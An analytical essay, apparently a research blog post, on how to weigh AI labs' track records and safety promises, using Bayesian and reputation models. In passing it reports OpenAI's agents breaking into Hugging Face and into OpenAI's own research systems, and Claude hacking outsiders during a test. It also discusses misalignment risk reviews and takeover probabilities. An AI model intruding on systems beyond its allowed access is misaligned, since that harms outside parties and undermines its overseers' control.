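OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" its work. It says it acted on that promise in summer 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.

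On July 20, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down the service this training ran on. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The pause lasted two weeks. During that time, some other work resumed under stronger controls, and most of the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models went to testing the new protections.

On August 7 OpenAI restricted Astra further because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

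A deferrer can count this as a promise kept, because OpenAI gave something up when it stopped training its most valuable models, and nobody forced it to stop. A skeptic can reply that the August restrictions slowed one model while the company as a whole trained about as much as before. Both are right, because OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe but never said what it would then do with the chips.

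Outsiders know about the shift only because OpenAI published it. OpenAI itself also drew the awkward conclusion that any discussion of slowing down has to cover what happens to the freed computing power. This candour counts in its favour, whether or not one thinks it broke its promise.

### Warnings that have not come true

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose described how AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world", so people start to discount the predictions. Labs warn about their own products, so skeptics can count these warnings as failed forecasts too.

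Most of the AI warnings listed as failed forecasts don't belong on that list. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was worried about disinformation and other misuse, and it never predicted a catastrophe. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training gave no date for a disaster. Proposing a precaution is different from predicting what will happen without it, just as buying fire insurance is different from predicting a fire. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in five to 20 years, a range that runs until 2043.

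Warnings that come with a probability are also hard to refute. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that misaligned AI will take over the world within ten years. If an observer starts out thinking he is as likely to be right as someone who puts the chance at zero, ten years without a takeover should lower the observer's confidence in Greenblatt only from 50% to 44%, because he gave that outcome 80% and the other person gave it 100%. One year without a takeover should lower it by only about half a percentage point.

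This protects people who give warnings rather too well, because almost nothing can count against them for years. Their near-term predictions are a better test. Labs warned that their models were becoming capable hackers, and OpenAI's agents proved them right at Hugging Face in July 2026. Other near-term warnings are too vague to test. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes a prediction that AI's capabilities will be "quite scary" within six months to a year. The deadline falls in 2027, but people will disagree about whether the capabilities are scary. In his January essay, Amodei expected AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which could mean anything from new software to mass layoffs.

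A warning can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. Programmers spent years fixing old software before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. If a lab pauses training because of a danger and nothing happens, outsiders often can't tell whether the pause worked or the danger was never there.

### Two graders and one record

Suppose that 30% of a lab's claims are ambiguous and that the lab clearly keeps 60% of the rest, or 42% of the total. A strict grader who counts every ambiguous claim as broken will settle on a reliability of 42%, while a generous grader who counts them all as kept will settle on 72%. As in the earlier example, where one claim in five was disputed, a longer record doesn't close the gap, which stays equal to the share of ambiguous claims.

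People who start out agreeing can disagree more as the record grows. Suppose both graders start with a Beta(5, 5) prior, so each expects the lab to keep half its claims. Their estimates are 15 percentage points apart after ten claims, 25 after 50, and 27 after 100.

The effect on their views of the lab's character is much larger. Suppose both graders think a trustworthy lab keeps 80% of its claims and an untrustworthy one keeps 50%, and both start with even odds that this lab is trustworthy. After 100 claims, the generous grader has counted 72 as kept and puts the odds that the lab is trustworthy at more than 3,000 to 1. The strict grader has counted 42 and puts the odds that it isn't at hundreds of trillions to 1. They saw the same events and agree about what each outcome would mean, so their disagreement comes entirely from how they scored 30 claims.

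Both graders are far too confident, because they treat their own rulings on ambiguous claims as facts. If the generous grader gave each ambiguous claim a 70% chance of having been kept, and the strict one gave it 30%, they would estimate that the lab kept 63% and 51% of its claims. Leaving the ambiguous claims out would bring both estimates to 60%, but it would also let a lab protect its record by wording its doubtful claims loosely. If only a fifth of the ambiguous claims would have counted as kept had they been worded precisely, the lab's real rate is 48%.

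### Settling the terms in advance

Deciding how to grade a claim before anyone knows the outcome leaves fewer ambiguous cases. Amodei, for example, could have predicted that by September 10, 2025, AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main codebase over the previous month, according to a count checked by an outside firm. It would then have been clear that the forecast failed, without that autumn's dispute over scripts.

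Such a claim also needs a judge whom both sides accept. METR already does something similar for Anthropic's arguments about risk. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses each major claim on stated dimensions, such as whether the company explained its evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. But the review grades arguments, not outcomes, and part of the evidence is private. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to make the labs' safety frameworks mandatory and have outside auditors and governments enforce them. Anthropic also wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and "who adjudicates".

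Precise terms have a drawback, because what is easy to count is often not what matters. Greenblatt thinks the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up engineers, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, and the company called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain. A lab that chooses its own measure can choose an easy one, so it helps if a skeptic has a say in the criteria.

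Forecasters should also state a probability. Without one, people can only mark a forecast right or wrong, which is unfair to someone who thought an event was 60% likely. A scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number. A rule is called proper if forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The logarithmic rule, which is proper, scores a forecast by the base-two logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the units are bits.

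Under a logarithmic scoring rule, someone who believes an event is 65% likely and says so can expect to score −0.93 bits on average. If they say 90% to sound bolder, they can expect −1.26. Exaggeration attracts headlines, but here it lowers the expected score by about a third of a bit per forecast.

Greenblatt used the same idea to decide how much Amodei's missed forecast should count. Amodei had given no probability. Greenblatt inferred from "three to six months" that Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, and that he therefore saw about a 65% chance of reaching the 90% mark within six months and a 35% chance of missing it. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail but had not written down a full set of probabilities either. He guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei.

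One bit means that the winner gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the loser did. If Greenblatt had put 80% on a miss, the ratio would be 0.80/0.35, or 2.3, which is 1.2 bits. An observer who had thought the two equally good forecasters should then be about 70% confident that Greenblatt is the better one. Even if he had been certain of a miss, he would have won only 1.5 bits. The broken claim that earlier took an undecided person from 50% to 20% counted for two bits.

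One missed forecast by someone who was only 65% sure is weak evidence. But the 65% is Greenblatt's reading of a casual remark, which Amodei could have made clear by giving a probability. The result depends heavily on that reading. Greenblatt would have won three bits if Amodei had meant 90%, but only 0.8 if he had meant 55%.

The forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will provide stronger evidence if it comes true than if it fails. Greenblatt reads Anthropic as giving it about a 50% chance, while he gives it 6%. If it fails, Greenblatt gains 0.9 bits, which would move an observer who was undecided between the two to 65% in his favour. If it comes true, Anthropic gains three bits, and the observer would move to 89% in the company's favour. A deferrer and a skeptic who accept these numbers and the July 2027 test now will have to update in the same direction when the result is known.

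Greenblatt worries that grading the labs harshly will teach them to stop making predictions. A company that makes no forecasts has no failed ones, while Anthropic has several because it was willing to give dates. He therefore wants outsiders to praise specific forecasts even when they fail, and he wants Anthropic to make more of them, three to 12 months ahead and with clear criteria. Clark's forecast about AI training its successor comes closest to this so far. It has a probability and a deadline, but it still needs a definition of "fully" and someone to judge the outcome. OpenAI's automated researcher is not due until March 2028, so the company has more than a year to publish the test the system must pass.

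## Whether a lab with new staff and new incentives is the same source

By March 2028, when OpenAI's forecast of an automated researcher comes due, the company may have public shareholders, new executives and few of the safety staff who worked there when Altman made the forecast. People will still count the result as part of OpenAI's record. The argument for convergence assumes that a lab remains the same source over time. If labs change, their older claims should count for less, and the total evidence in a record can stop growing even as people add new claims.

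### A record that fades

In the Beta example, the deferrer started at 0.8 and the skeptic at 0.2, each as sure as if they had already seen ten claims, and 110 shared outcomes brought them within 0.05 of each other. Suppose both now suspect that the lab may have changed, so after each claim they replace a tenth of the record's weight with their own prior. The latest claim then counts as 0.9 of a claim, the one before it as 0.81, and the seventh most recent as a little under half. The whole record never counts for more than nine claims, while each person's prior still counts for ten. The gap falls to 0.38 after ten claims and then levels off near 6/19, or 0.32, however many more claims they see.

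The result depends on how much of the record people replace.

| Share of the record replaced after each claim | Most the record can be worth | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 claims | 0.06 |
| 2% | 49 claims | 0.10 |
| 5% | 19 claims | 0.21 |
| 10% | 9 claims | 0.32 |
| 20% | 4 claims | 0.43 |

Nobody knows which row fits the AI labs. It depends on how fast claims resolve compared with how fast a lab changes. If readers replace a quarter of the record each year, a lab with 50 independent claims resolving annually builds up a record worth 150 claims, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. A lab with four a year never gets past 12, and the gap stays at 0.27. The labs are probably closer to four than to 50, because claims that a lab publishes together count as far fewer independent claims.

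Letting old evidence fade makes each person more accurate when a lab has changed. In an earlier example, a lab kept 45 of its first 50 claims and then, under new management, half of the next 20. The deferrer's and the skeptic's estimates ended at 0.79 and 0.71, both far too high. If they had replaced a tenth of the record after each claim, their estimates would have been about 0.68 and 0.36. Both are closer to the true figure of 0.5 but much further from each other.

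The gap survives because each person falls back on their own prior as old evidence is discounted. That makes sense if the prior applies to any management the lab might get, as when a skeptic thinks commercial pressure would corrupt whoever was in charge. But if the prior is a judgment of the particular people who ran the lab in 2023, it is old evidence too and should be discounted with the rest, which would bring the two people's estimates within half a point of each other after 50 claims.

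### Labs that know people are keeping score

A real lab knows that people are judging it, and economists have studied how that affects conduct. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) models a firm that serves an endless line of customers and is permanently either committed or ordinary. A committed firm always does good work. An ordinary firm would earn more on any one job by cutting corners, but it may do good work to look committed. Customers see only results, which depend partly on luck. The paper proves that if the firm is ordinary, customers will eventually become certain of it.

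Their proof assumes the opposite, that customers stay unsure forever. The results of the two kinds of firm would then have to look alike in the long run, so customers would expect good work from either. But by that stage a single result hardly affects what customers think. With the earlier rates of 90% and 60%, a broken claim lowers an undecided reader's confidence in the firm to 20%, but lowers 99.9% confidence only to 99.6%. The ordinary firm can therefore cut a corner with almost no harm to its reputation. It does so repeatedly, and its results eventually show customers which kind of firm it is.

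This supports convergence, since a lab that is only acting trustworthy can't keep up the act forever. It helps little in judging a young lab, because the proof doesn't show when the act will end. A patient ordinary firm also behaves well for a long time at the start, while its reputation is worth building, so we should expect a few good years whether or not a lab is trustworthy. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a theory of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing people's doubt about whom they are dealing with.

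Staff turnover could give a lab a continuing incentive to work for its reputation. In the model in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000), a competent firm can make a costly effort and an inept one can't. Occasionally someone else takes over the firm without customers noticing. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013), a survey by the same economists, gives a simplified proof that if effort is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always works hard. If nobody can take over the firm, the incentive to work hard disappears, because customers become so sure the firm is competent that its effort no longer affects what they will pay.

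Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance after each claim that new people have taken over a lab, and that new people are as likely to be trustworthy as not. However many claims the lab keeps, these readers' confidence that it is trustworthy can't exceed 87%, and a single broken claim then lowers it to 61%. The lab can therefore always lose trust by breaking a claim. If the chance of a takeover is 1%, confidence can reach 98.5%, and a broken claim then lowers it by less than five points.

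People who keep suspecting that a lab may have gone bad give it a reason to stay good, unlike people who defer to it and have made up their minds. Too much turnover is also harmful. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation in Markets* that if the firm changes every period, past results carry no information and nobody makes an effort. Low effort is also an equilibrium at any rate of turnover, since a firm has no reason to work hard for customers who expect nothing from it.

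### Trust that grows until someone betrays it

A third model, from Phelan's *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006), explains why betrayals come at irregular times. Households decide each period whether to produce something. A trustworthy government always takes a modest tax, while an opportunistic one can take the tax or confiscate everything. Either kind can turn into the other without the households seeing it, but confiscation is public and proves that the government is opportunistic.

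An opportunistic government can't always confiscate in equilibrium. If it did, one period without confiscation would almost prove a government trustworthy, so a government that had just betrayed households could regain a good reputation by holding off once. It can't always refrain from confiscating either, because households would then trust it fully whatever it had done before, and it would lose nothing by betraying them. So for some time after a betrayal it chooses at random whether to confiscate, and households slowly come to trust it again.

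The table gives an example in which households produce as long as they think the chance of confiscation is at most 40%, and each kind of government has a 1% chance per period of turning into the other.

| Good periods since the last betrayal | Households' belief that the government is trustworthy | Chance that an opportunistic government confiscates now | Chance of confiscation as households see it |
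|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 44% | 40% |
| 6 | 47% | 76% | 40% |
| 7 | 78% | 100% | 22% |
| 8 or more | 99% | 100% | 1% |

A government that has betrayed people recently is much more likely to do it again than one with a long clean run, which supports giving recent failures extra weight. But an opportunistic government that reaches the bottom rows is certain to confiscate, and it does so when households trust it most and there is most to take. So a long clean record is a good reason to expect the next promise to hold, but it is of little use for judging how much one would lose if the promise were broken.

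The comparison with AI labs is loose. Everyone in Phelan's model sees a confiscation, whereas a lab's lapses are usually partial and disputed. The model also has other equilibria if governments can follow more complicated strategies. Phelan concedes that it doesn't produce one common pattern, in which trust falls before any betrayal. He conjectures that it would if the government's need for money varied visibly over time, because people would become wary when a fiscal crisis was approaching. Something similar may be true of companies that are about to raise a great deal of money.

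### What changed in 2026

In mid-September, Olson reported that Anthropic was expected to file within days for a stock market listing. It sought to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and many expected the listing to be the largest ever. Shareholders will gain from fast growth, so if Phelan's conjecture is right, outsiders should be warier of Anthropic's promises to hold back.

A listing should also make some of the lab's statements more reliable, because US law lets investors sue over material falsehoods in a prospectus. That may be partly why Anthropic sounded closer to its own threshold when it addressed investors in November than in its August risk report, though three more months of progress could also explain the difference.

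OpenAI has been reorganizing as it prepares to go public. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", Calcalist reported. OpenAI had already closed its AGI readiness and mission alignment teams, and the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

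The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* connects the decision to Altman's instruction that staff cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. It adds that, by Business Insider's count, 12 executives had already left in 2026. Outsiders can no longer compare one team's assessments from year to year, though Brockman may be right that safety staff have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the models.

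#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later the three denied the allegation in an open letter to the company's safety bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

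*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' side in more detail. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

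Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not said what the three shared. The researchers also warned that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak, which matters even if OpenAI's account is right. METR learns a good deal from staff who are willing to talk to it. If staff have become more cautious, a future METR report that finds nothing wrong at OpenAI will be weaker evidence than an earlier one would have been.

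Even if the dismissals count against OpenAI, however, they are poor evidence that it has changed, because it made similar ones in 2024. That year it fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, also for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Early in 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false".

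#### People who left

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), critics suggest that the episode was a publicity operation. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund many people who warn about AI, also invest in Anthropic. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

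A resignation can show outsiders what someone with inside knowledge thinks of the company, and it also changes who will write the next report. Coxon's accusation matters mainly for the first reason. He said that both companies were behaving irresponsibly, which is a judgment on how they have been run and only partly a claim that they have got worse. Robinson's departure is more relevant to the track record, because anyone who had learned to trust OpenAI's safety reports had partly learned to trust the person in charge of them.

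Resignations can also make a lab less cautious without anyone changing their mind, if the people most worried about safety are the most likely to leave. A handful of public departures is a poor guide to how far this has gone, because people who leave contentedly seldom post about it.

#### Has anything tested Anthropic's governance?

Joshua Achiam, who used to head OpenAI's mission alignment team, has argued that Anthropic's governance has not yet been tested. Under the company's unusual structure, a trust whose members own no shares in it can choose a majority of its board. Achiam says nobody knows how well such arrangements work until they have to stop the company from doing something it badly wants to do.

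Keeping one painful promise can be stronger evidence of trustworthiness than keeping many easy ones. Suppose a trustworthy lab keeps 99% of its easy promises and an untrustworthy one keeps 97%. If a reader starts out 50% confident that a lab is trustworthy, seeing it keep fifty easy promises in a row raises that confidence only to 74%. If a trustworthy lab keeps a painful promise 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20%, seeing the lab keep a single painful promise raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%.

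One answer is that Anthropic has already faced some tests. It let METR study its internal data and publish the conclusion that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. A lab mainly concerned with its image would probably not have allowed that. But Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause alone once competition made keeping it a disadvantage, and Achiam could fairly say that a failed test would look like this, however openly the company did it.

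Another reply is that OpenAI's governance has been tested and did worse. Its board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. That is a fair response to anyone who thinks OpenAI is safer, but it doesn't make Anthropic's structure any better tested. Anthropic's listing will probably test it, once slowing down would cost outside shareholders money.

### The same people with the same warnings

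Those who think the labs are still the same source can point out that their leaders' message has changed little. Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Alexander is responding to the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share price or to get rules that favour them.

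His best example is Amodei. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

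Alexander also cites people who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began giving similar warnings that year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company valued at $3 billion.

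This is a strong reply to the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch. A chief executive might talk about extinction in 2026 even if he didn't believe in it, but Amodei had very little reason to pretend in 2013. Thayer's point about shared funding weakens the testimony of some campaigners, but it hardly affects that of academics answering a survey.

Amodei's message about the dangers of AI stayed the same from 2017 to 2026, which suggests that he sincerely believes it. This is much weaker evidence that the labs are as reliable as they were, and it doesn't show that he keeps promises. In 2017 he worried that competition would make labs careless and hoped for cooperation instead. In 2026 Anthropic gave competition as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone, and offered to slow down if others verifiably did. The company's commitment changed partly because of the competition he had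 warned about.

Constancy also doesn't show that Amodei is well informed. He couldn't have based a warning in 2013 on how today's models behave, and someone who has feared AI for 13 years would probably still warn about it if the latest models were fairly safe. Listeners can therefore learn little about those models from his general alarm. They can learn more from specific statements that could have turned out differently, such as Anthropic's figure for the speed-up of its research. Agreement among independent experts is evidence that the danger is real, so people need to rely less on the labs' word about that, but it is hardly evidence about whether a lab reports its test results fairly.

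### Whose record it is

The 2017 story also raises the question of whether a track record belongs to a company or to the people who worked there. Amodei and Brockman wanted different things from OpenAI. Amodei was one of its senior researchers when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, and he later left to help found Anthropic. This makes it unclear which company should get credit for that caution, since he is no longer at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist at the time.

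The company is the obvious unit for judging a track record because it signs the commitments, governments regulate it, and its record is the longest. But a company can keep its name after everyone who earned its reputation has left. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, models a market in which people buy and sell firms' names, and finds that able buyers can't outbid less able ones for the good names. The result is worse in Mailath and Samuelson's model, where competent newcomers prefer a middling name that they can improve, while inept ones tend to buy either a poor name or an excellent one that they can run down.

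People rarely buy an AI lab's name outright, but new executives inherit its good reputation when they take the job. Nobody has shown that careless executives seek out the most trusted labs. Still, the models suggest that a good reputation alone is weak evidence about people who have just inherited it.

Smaller units are more precise but leave less evidence about each one. If 110 shared outcomes count towards one record, the deferrer and the skeptic in the Beta example end up 0.05 apart. If the same outcomes are split evenly among 11 separate units, the two end up 0.30 apart on each unit. A compromise is to give less weight to claims from a lab's other units. If a team has ten claims of its own, and 100 claims from the rest of the company each count a fifth as much, the total is equivalent to 30 claims and the gap is 0.15.

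The best unit probably depends on what makes the claim come true:

- A benchmark score depends mostly on the lab's testing procedure, so its record should survive a change of chief executive but not a change of method. Epoch AI's comparisons are a record of this kind.
- A forecast belongs to the forecaster. Amodei's missed deadline for AI-written code says little about Jack Clark's judgment, though both are founders of Anthropic.
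- A risk report depends on the team that writes it and on the rules for what the company must disclose. OpenAI's reports lost some of their record when Robinson left.
- A promise binds the company, but its leaders and owners decide whether to keep it. Its record should lose weight when control changes, which makes a stock listing more important here than anywhere else.

Whichever unit people choose to judge, they can be tempted to change it when it suits them. A deferrer can dismiss OpenAI's broken pledge of computing power because the team involved no longer exists, and a skeptic can dismiss Anthropic's good years because they came before it had public shareholders to please. People can avoid this by deciding which events reduce a record's weight before they look at the record. The deferrer and the skeptic could agree now that a stock market listing will halve the weight of every earlier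 promise, kept or broken. If the listing came after 50 shared outcomes, the gap between their estimates would widen from 0.10 to 0.17.

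## Whether accuracy on checkable claims says anything about the rest

A lab's track record consists mostly of benchmark scores, proofs and dated forecasts, because outsiders can check those. They can rarely test the claims that matter most, such as how dangerous a lab's unreleased models are, and what they can test may mislead them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models rules that out and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

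Suppose honest and opportunistic labs both get 95% of their checkable claims right, but honest labs also get 95% of their uncheckable claims right, while opportunistic labs get only half. A correct checkable claim is then equally likely to come from either kind of lab, so its likelihood ratio is 1. After fifty such claims, the skeptic still puts the chance that the lab is honest at 20%, and the deferrer still puts it at 90%. Both think the next benchmark score has a 95% chance of being right, but for the next claim about internal risk, the deferrer's estimate is just over 90% and the skeptic's is 59%.

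This depends on the two kinds of lab being equally accurate on claims people can check. If the opportunistic lab got 94% of its checkable claims right, fifty correct claims in a row would raise the skeptic's probability that the lab is trustworthy from 20% to 30%. If it got 90% right, they would raise it to 79%.

### Telling the truth until a lie pays

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a listener must repeatedly decide whether to believe an adviser whose motives are unknown. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who gains when the listener goes wrong. The listener acts on each report and then learns whether it was true. Some reports matter much more than others. Because a lie exposes the enemy for good, an enemy may tell the truth on small matters and save the lie for a large one.

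A version with two reports shows when this is worthwhile. Each time, the listener states the probability of an event that seemed 50% likely beforehand. The listener loses the squared error multiplied by the importance of the question, and an enemy gains the same amount.

Suppose the listener is 80% confident that the adviser is a friend when the second report arrives. An enemy will lie in that report because it no longer has a reason to protect its record, so the listener puts 80% on what the adviser reports. The lie gains the enemy 0.8², or 0.64, times the importance of the question. If the listener had already caught the enemy lying, the listener would ignore the report and say 50%, and the enemy would gain only 0.25 times the importance. A clean record therefore gains the enemy an extra 0.39 times the importance of the second question. A lie in the first report would gain the full importance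 of the first question, because the listener believes that report completely. An enemy will tell the truth first if the second question matters at least 2.6 times as much as the first.

| Listener's trust at the start | How much more the second question must matter for an enemy to be sure to tell the truth first | Trust after a true first report, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times | 90% |
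| 80% | 2.6 times | 80% |
| 60% | 9.1 times | 60% |
| 20% | No amount is enough | 40% |

The 20% listener is different because an enemy has no good reputation with them to protect. In equilibrium, an enemy lies in the first report with probability 5/8, so a true report is evidence that the adviser is not an enemy, and it doubles the listener's trust to 40%. Listeners who mostly trust the adviser learn nothing from a true report, since they expect even an enemy to tell the truth at that stage. If labs behave like this, their accurate claims become less informative as people come to trust them.

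Outsiders may be worse off than Sobel's listener, who always finds out about a lie. A false statement about internal risk may never come to light, so an opportunistic lab doesn't have to wait for the right moment to lie. It could publish accurate benchmark scores and a misleading account of its safeguards in the same document every year. But Sobel's adviser is one person, and a lab employs many people, some of whom resign and talk. To mislead the public about safety work for long, a lab would need most of them to keep quiet.

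Sobel also allows an adviser to earn trust by performing useful services, and Amodei defends Anthropic partly in this way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which his examples of costly choices include delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it would be worth about $100 billion at the valuation Anthropic was seeking in September. A sacrifice separates honest labs from opportunistic ones only if an opportunist would find it too expensive, and $100 billion is a lot to pay for a good reputation. The contribution is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want than of whether a particular risk report is complete.

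### What could carry over

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a novice can use track records to choose between experts who disagree. Experts often make statements that a novice can't judge at the time but can easily judge later. Only someone who knows astronomy can work out the date of an eclipse decades ahead, but anyone can check on the day whether it happens. If an astronomer gets many such predictions right, the novice can infer that the astronomer has methods the novice lacks. Those methods should also work on questions the novice can never check.

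Accuracy on checkable claims is good evidence that the labs are competent, since a company that runs its public benchmarks carefully probably measures its internal models carefully too. It is weaker evidence that they are candid, because a lab that is accurate where outsiders can check may still mislead them elsewhere if it has an interest in doing so. Goldman treats an expert's interests and biases as a separate kind of evidence from their track record.

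Safety claims can also seldom be checked as decisively as a predicted eclipse. Suppose a lab puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and someone thinks there is a 20% chance that this figure is right and an 80% chance that the true figure is 1 in 20. A year without a catastrophe is 1.05 times as likely under the lab's figure (0.999/0.95), so it raises this person's confidence in that figure from 20% to 21%.

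Greenblatt's trust in a lab's statement depends on how the lab makes it. In Redwood Research's post about Amodei's claim that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, he says he simply believes specific, precise and non-speculative claims in the system cards Anthropic publishes about its models, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple factual questions, and suspects they are least reliable when Amodei has an incentive to mislead.

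On this view, a lab's record on checkable claims is evidence about its other claims to the extent that both go through the same checks. If the same people check a benchmark score and a figure from an internal survey before both go into a system card, a good record on benchmark scores is some evidence that the survey figure is accurate. It is little evidence about an answer in an interview, which nobody checks beforehand.

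Greenblatt also describes beliefs that no such procedure would catch. He writes that some Anthropic employees wrongly believed the company would not push the frontier, or that it would not impose large risks because it would follow its scaling policy. He thinks parts of the leadership knew these convenient beliefs were wrong and didn't correct them. A list of the company's claims would omit these beliefs, because it would cover only what the company said, not the misconceptions it left uncorrected.

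Anthropic's written statements have a mixed record:

- The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up of its research at 1.5 or more in late September. METR's estimate six weeks later was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.
- In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.
- In the February risk report, Anthropic counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", as METR discovered.
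- Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test. It later walked this back, according to Calvin, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.
- In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against misuse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

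Only the survey answer was a false figure, and it was a small one. The letter to Congress was an interpretation, and the gap was a problem Anthropic had failed to find. So Greenblatt's rule seems sound for statements about what a lab measured, but it is less reliable for a lab's interpretation of its measurements and for statements that the lab looked for a problem and found none.

### Three reviews of a low risk

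Anthropic's claims that its models pose little risk of catastrophe are a harder test. METR has reviewed several of them, including the three below. Misalignment, in the second row, means a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

| Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| February report: the risk from automated research is very low | Agreed | The evidence was inadequate |
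| August report: the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Agreed, as a best guess | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| August report: the risk from automated research is low | Agreed | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |

These three claims held up, but they hardly help to tell an honest lab from an opportunistic one, because a lab that wrote "low" whatever it found would also have been right all three times.

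METR agreed with the February conclusion, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

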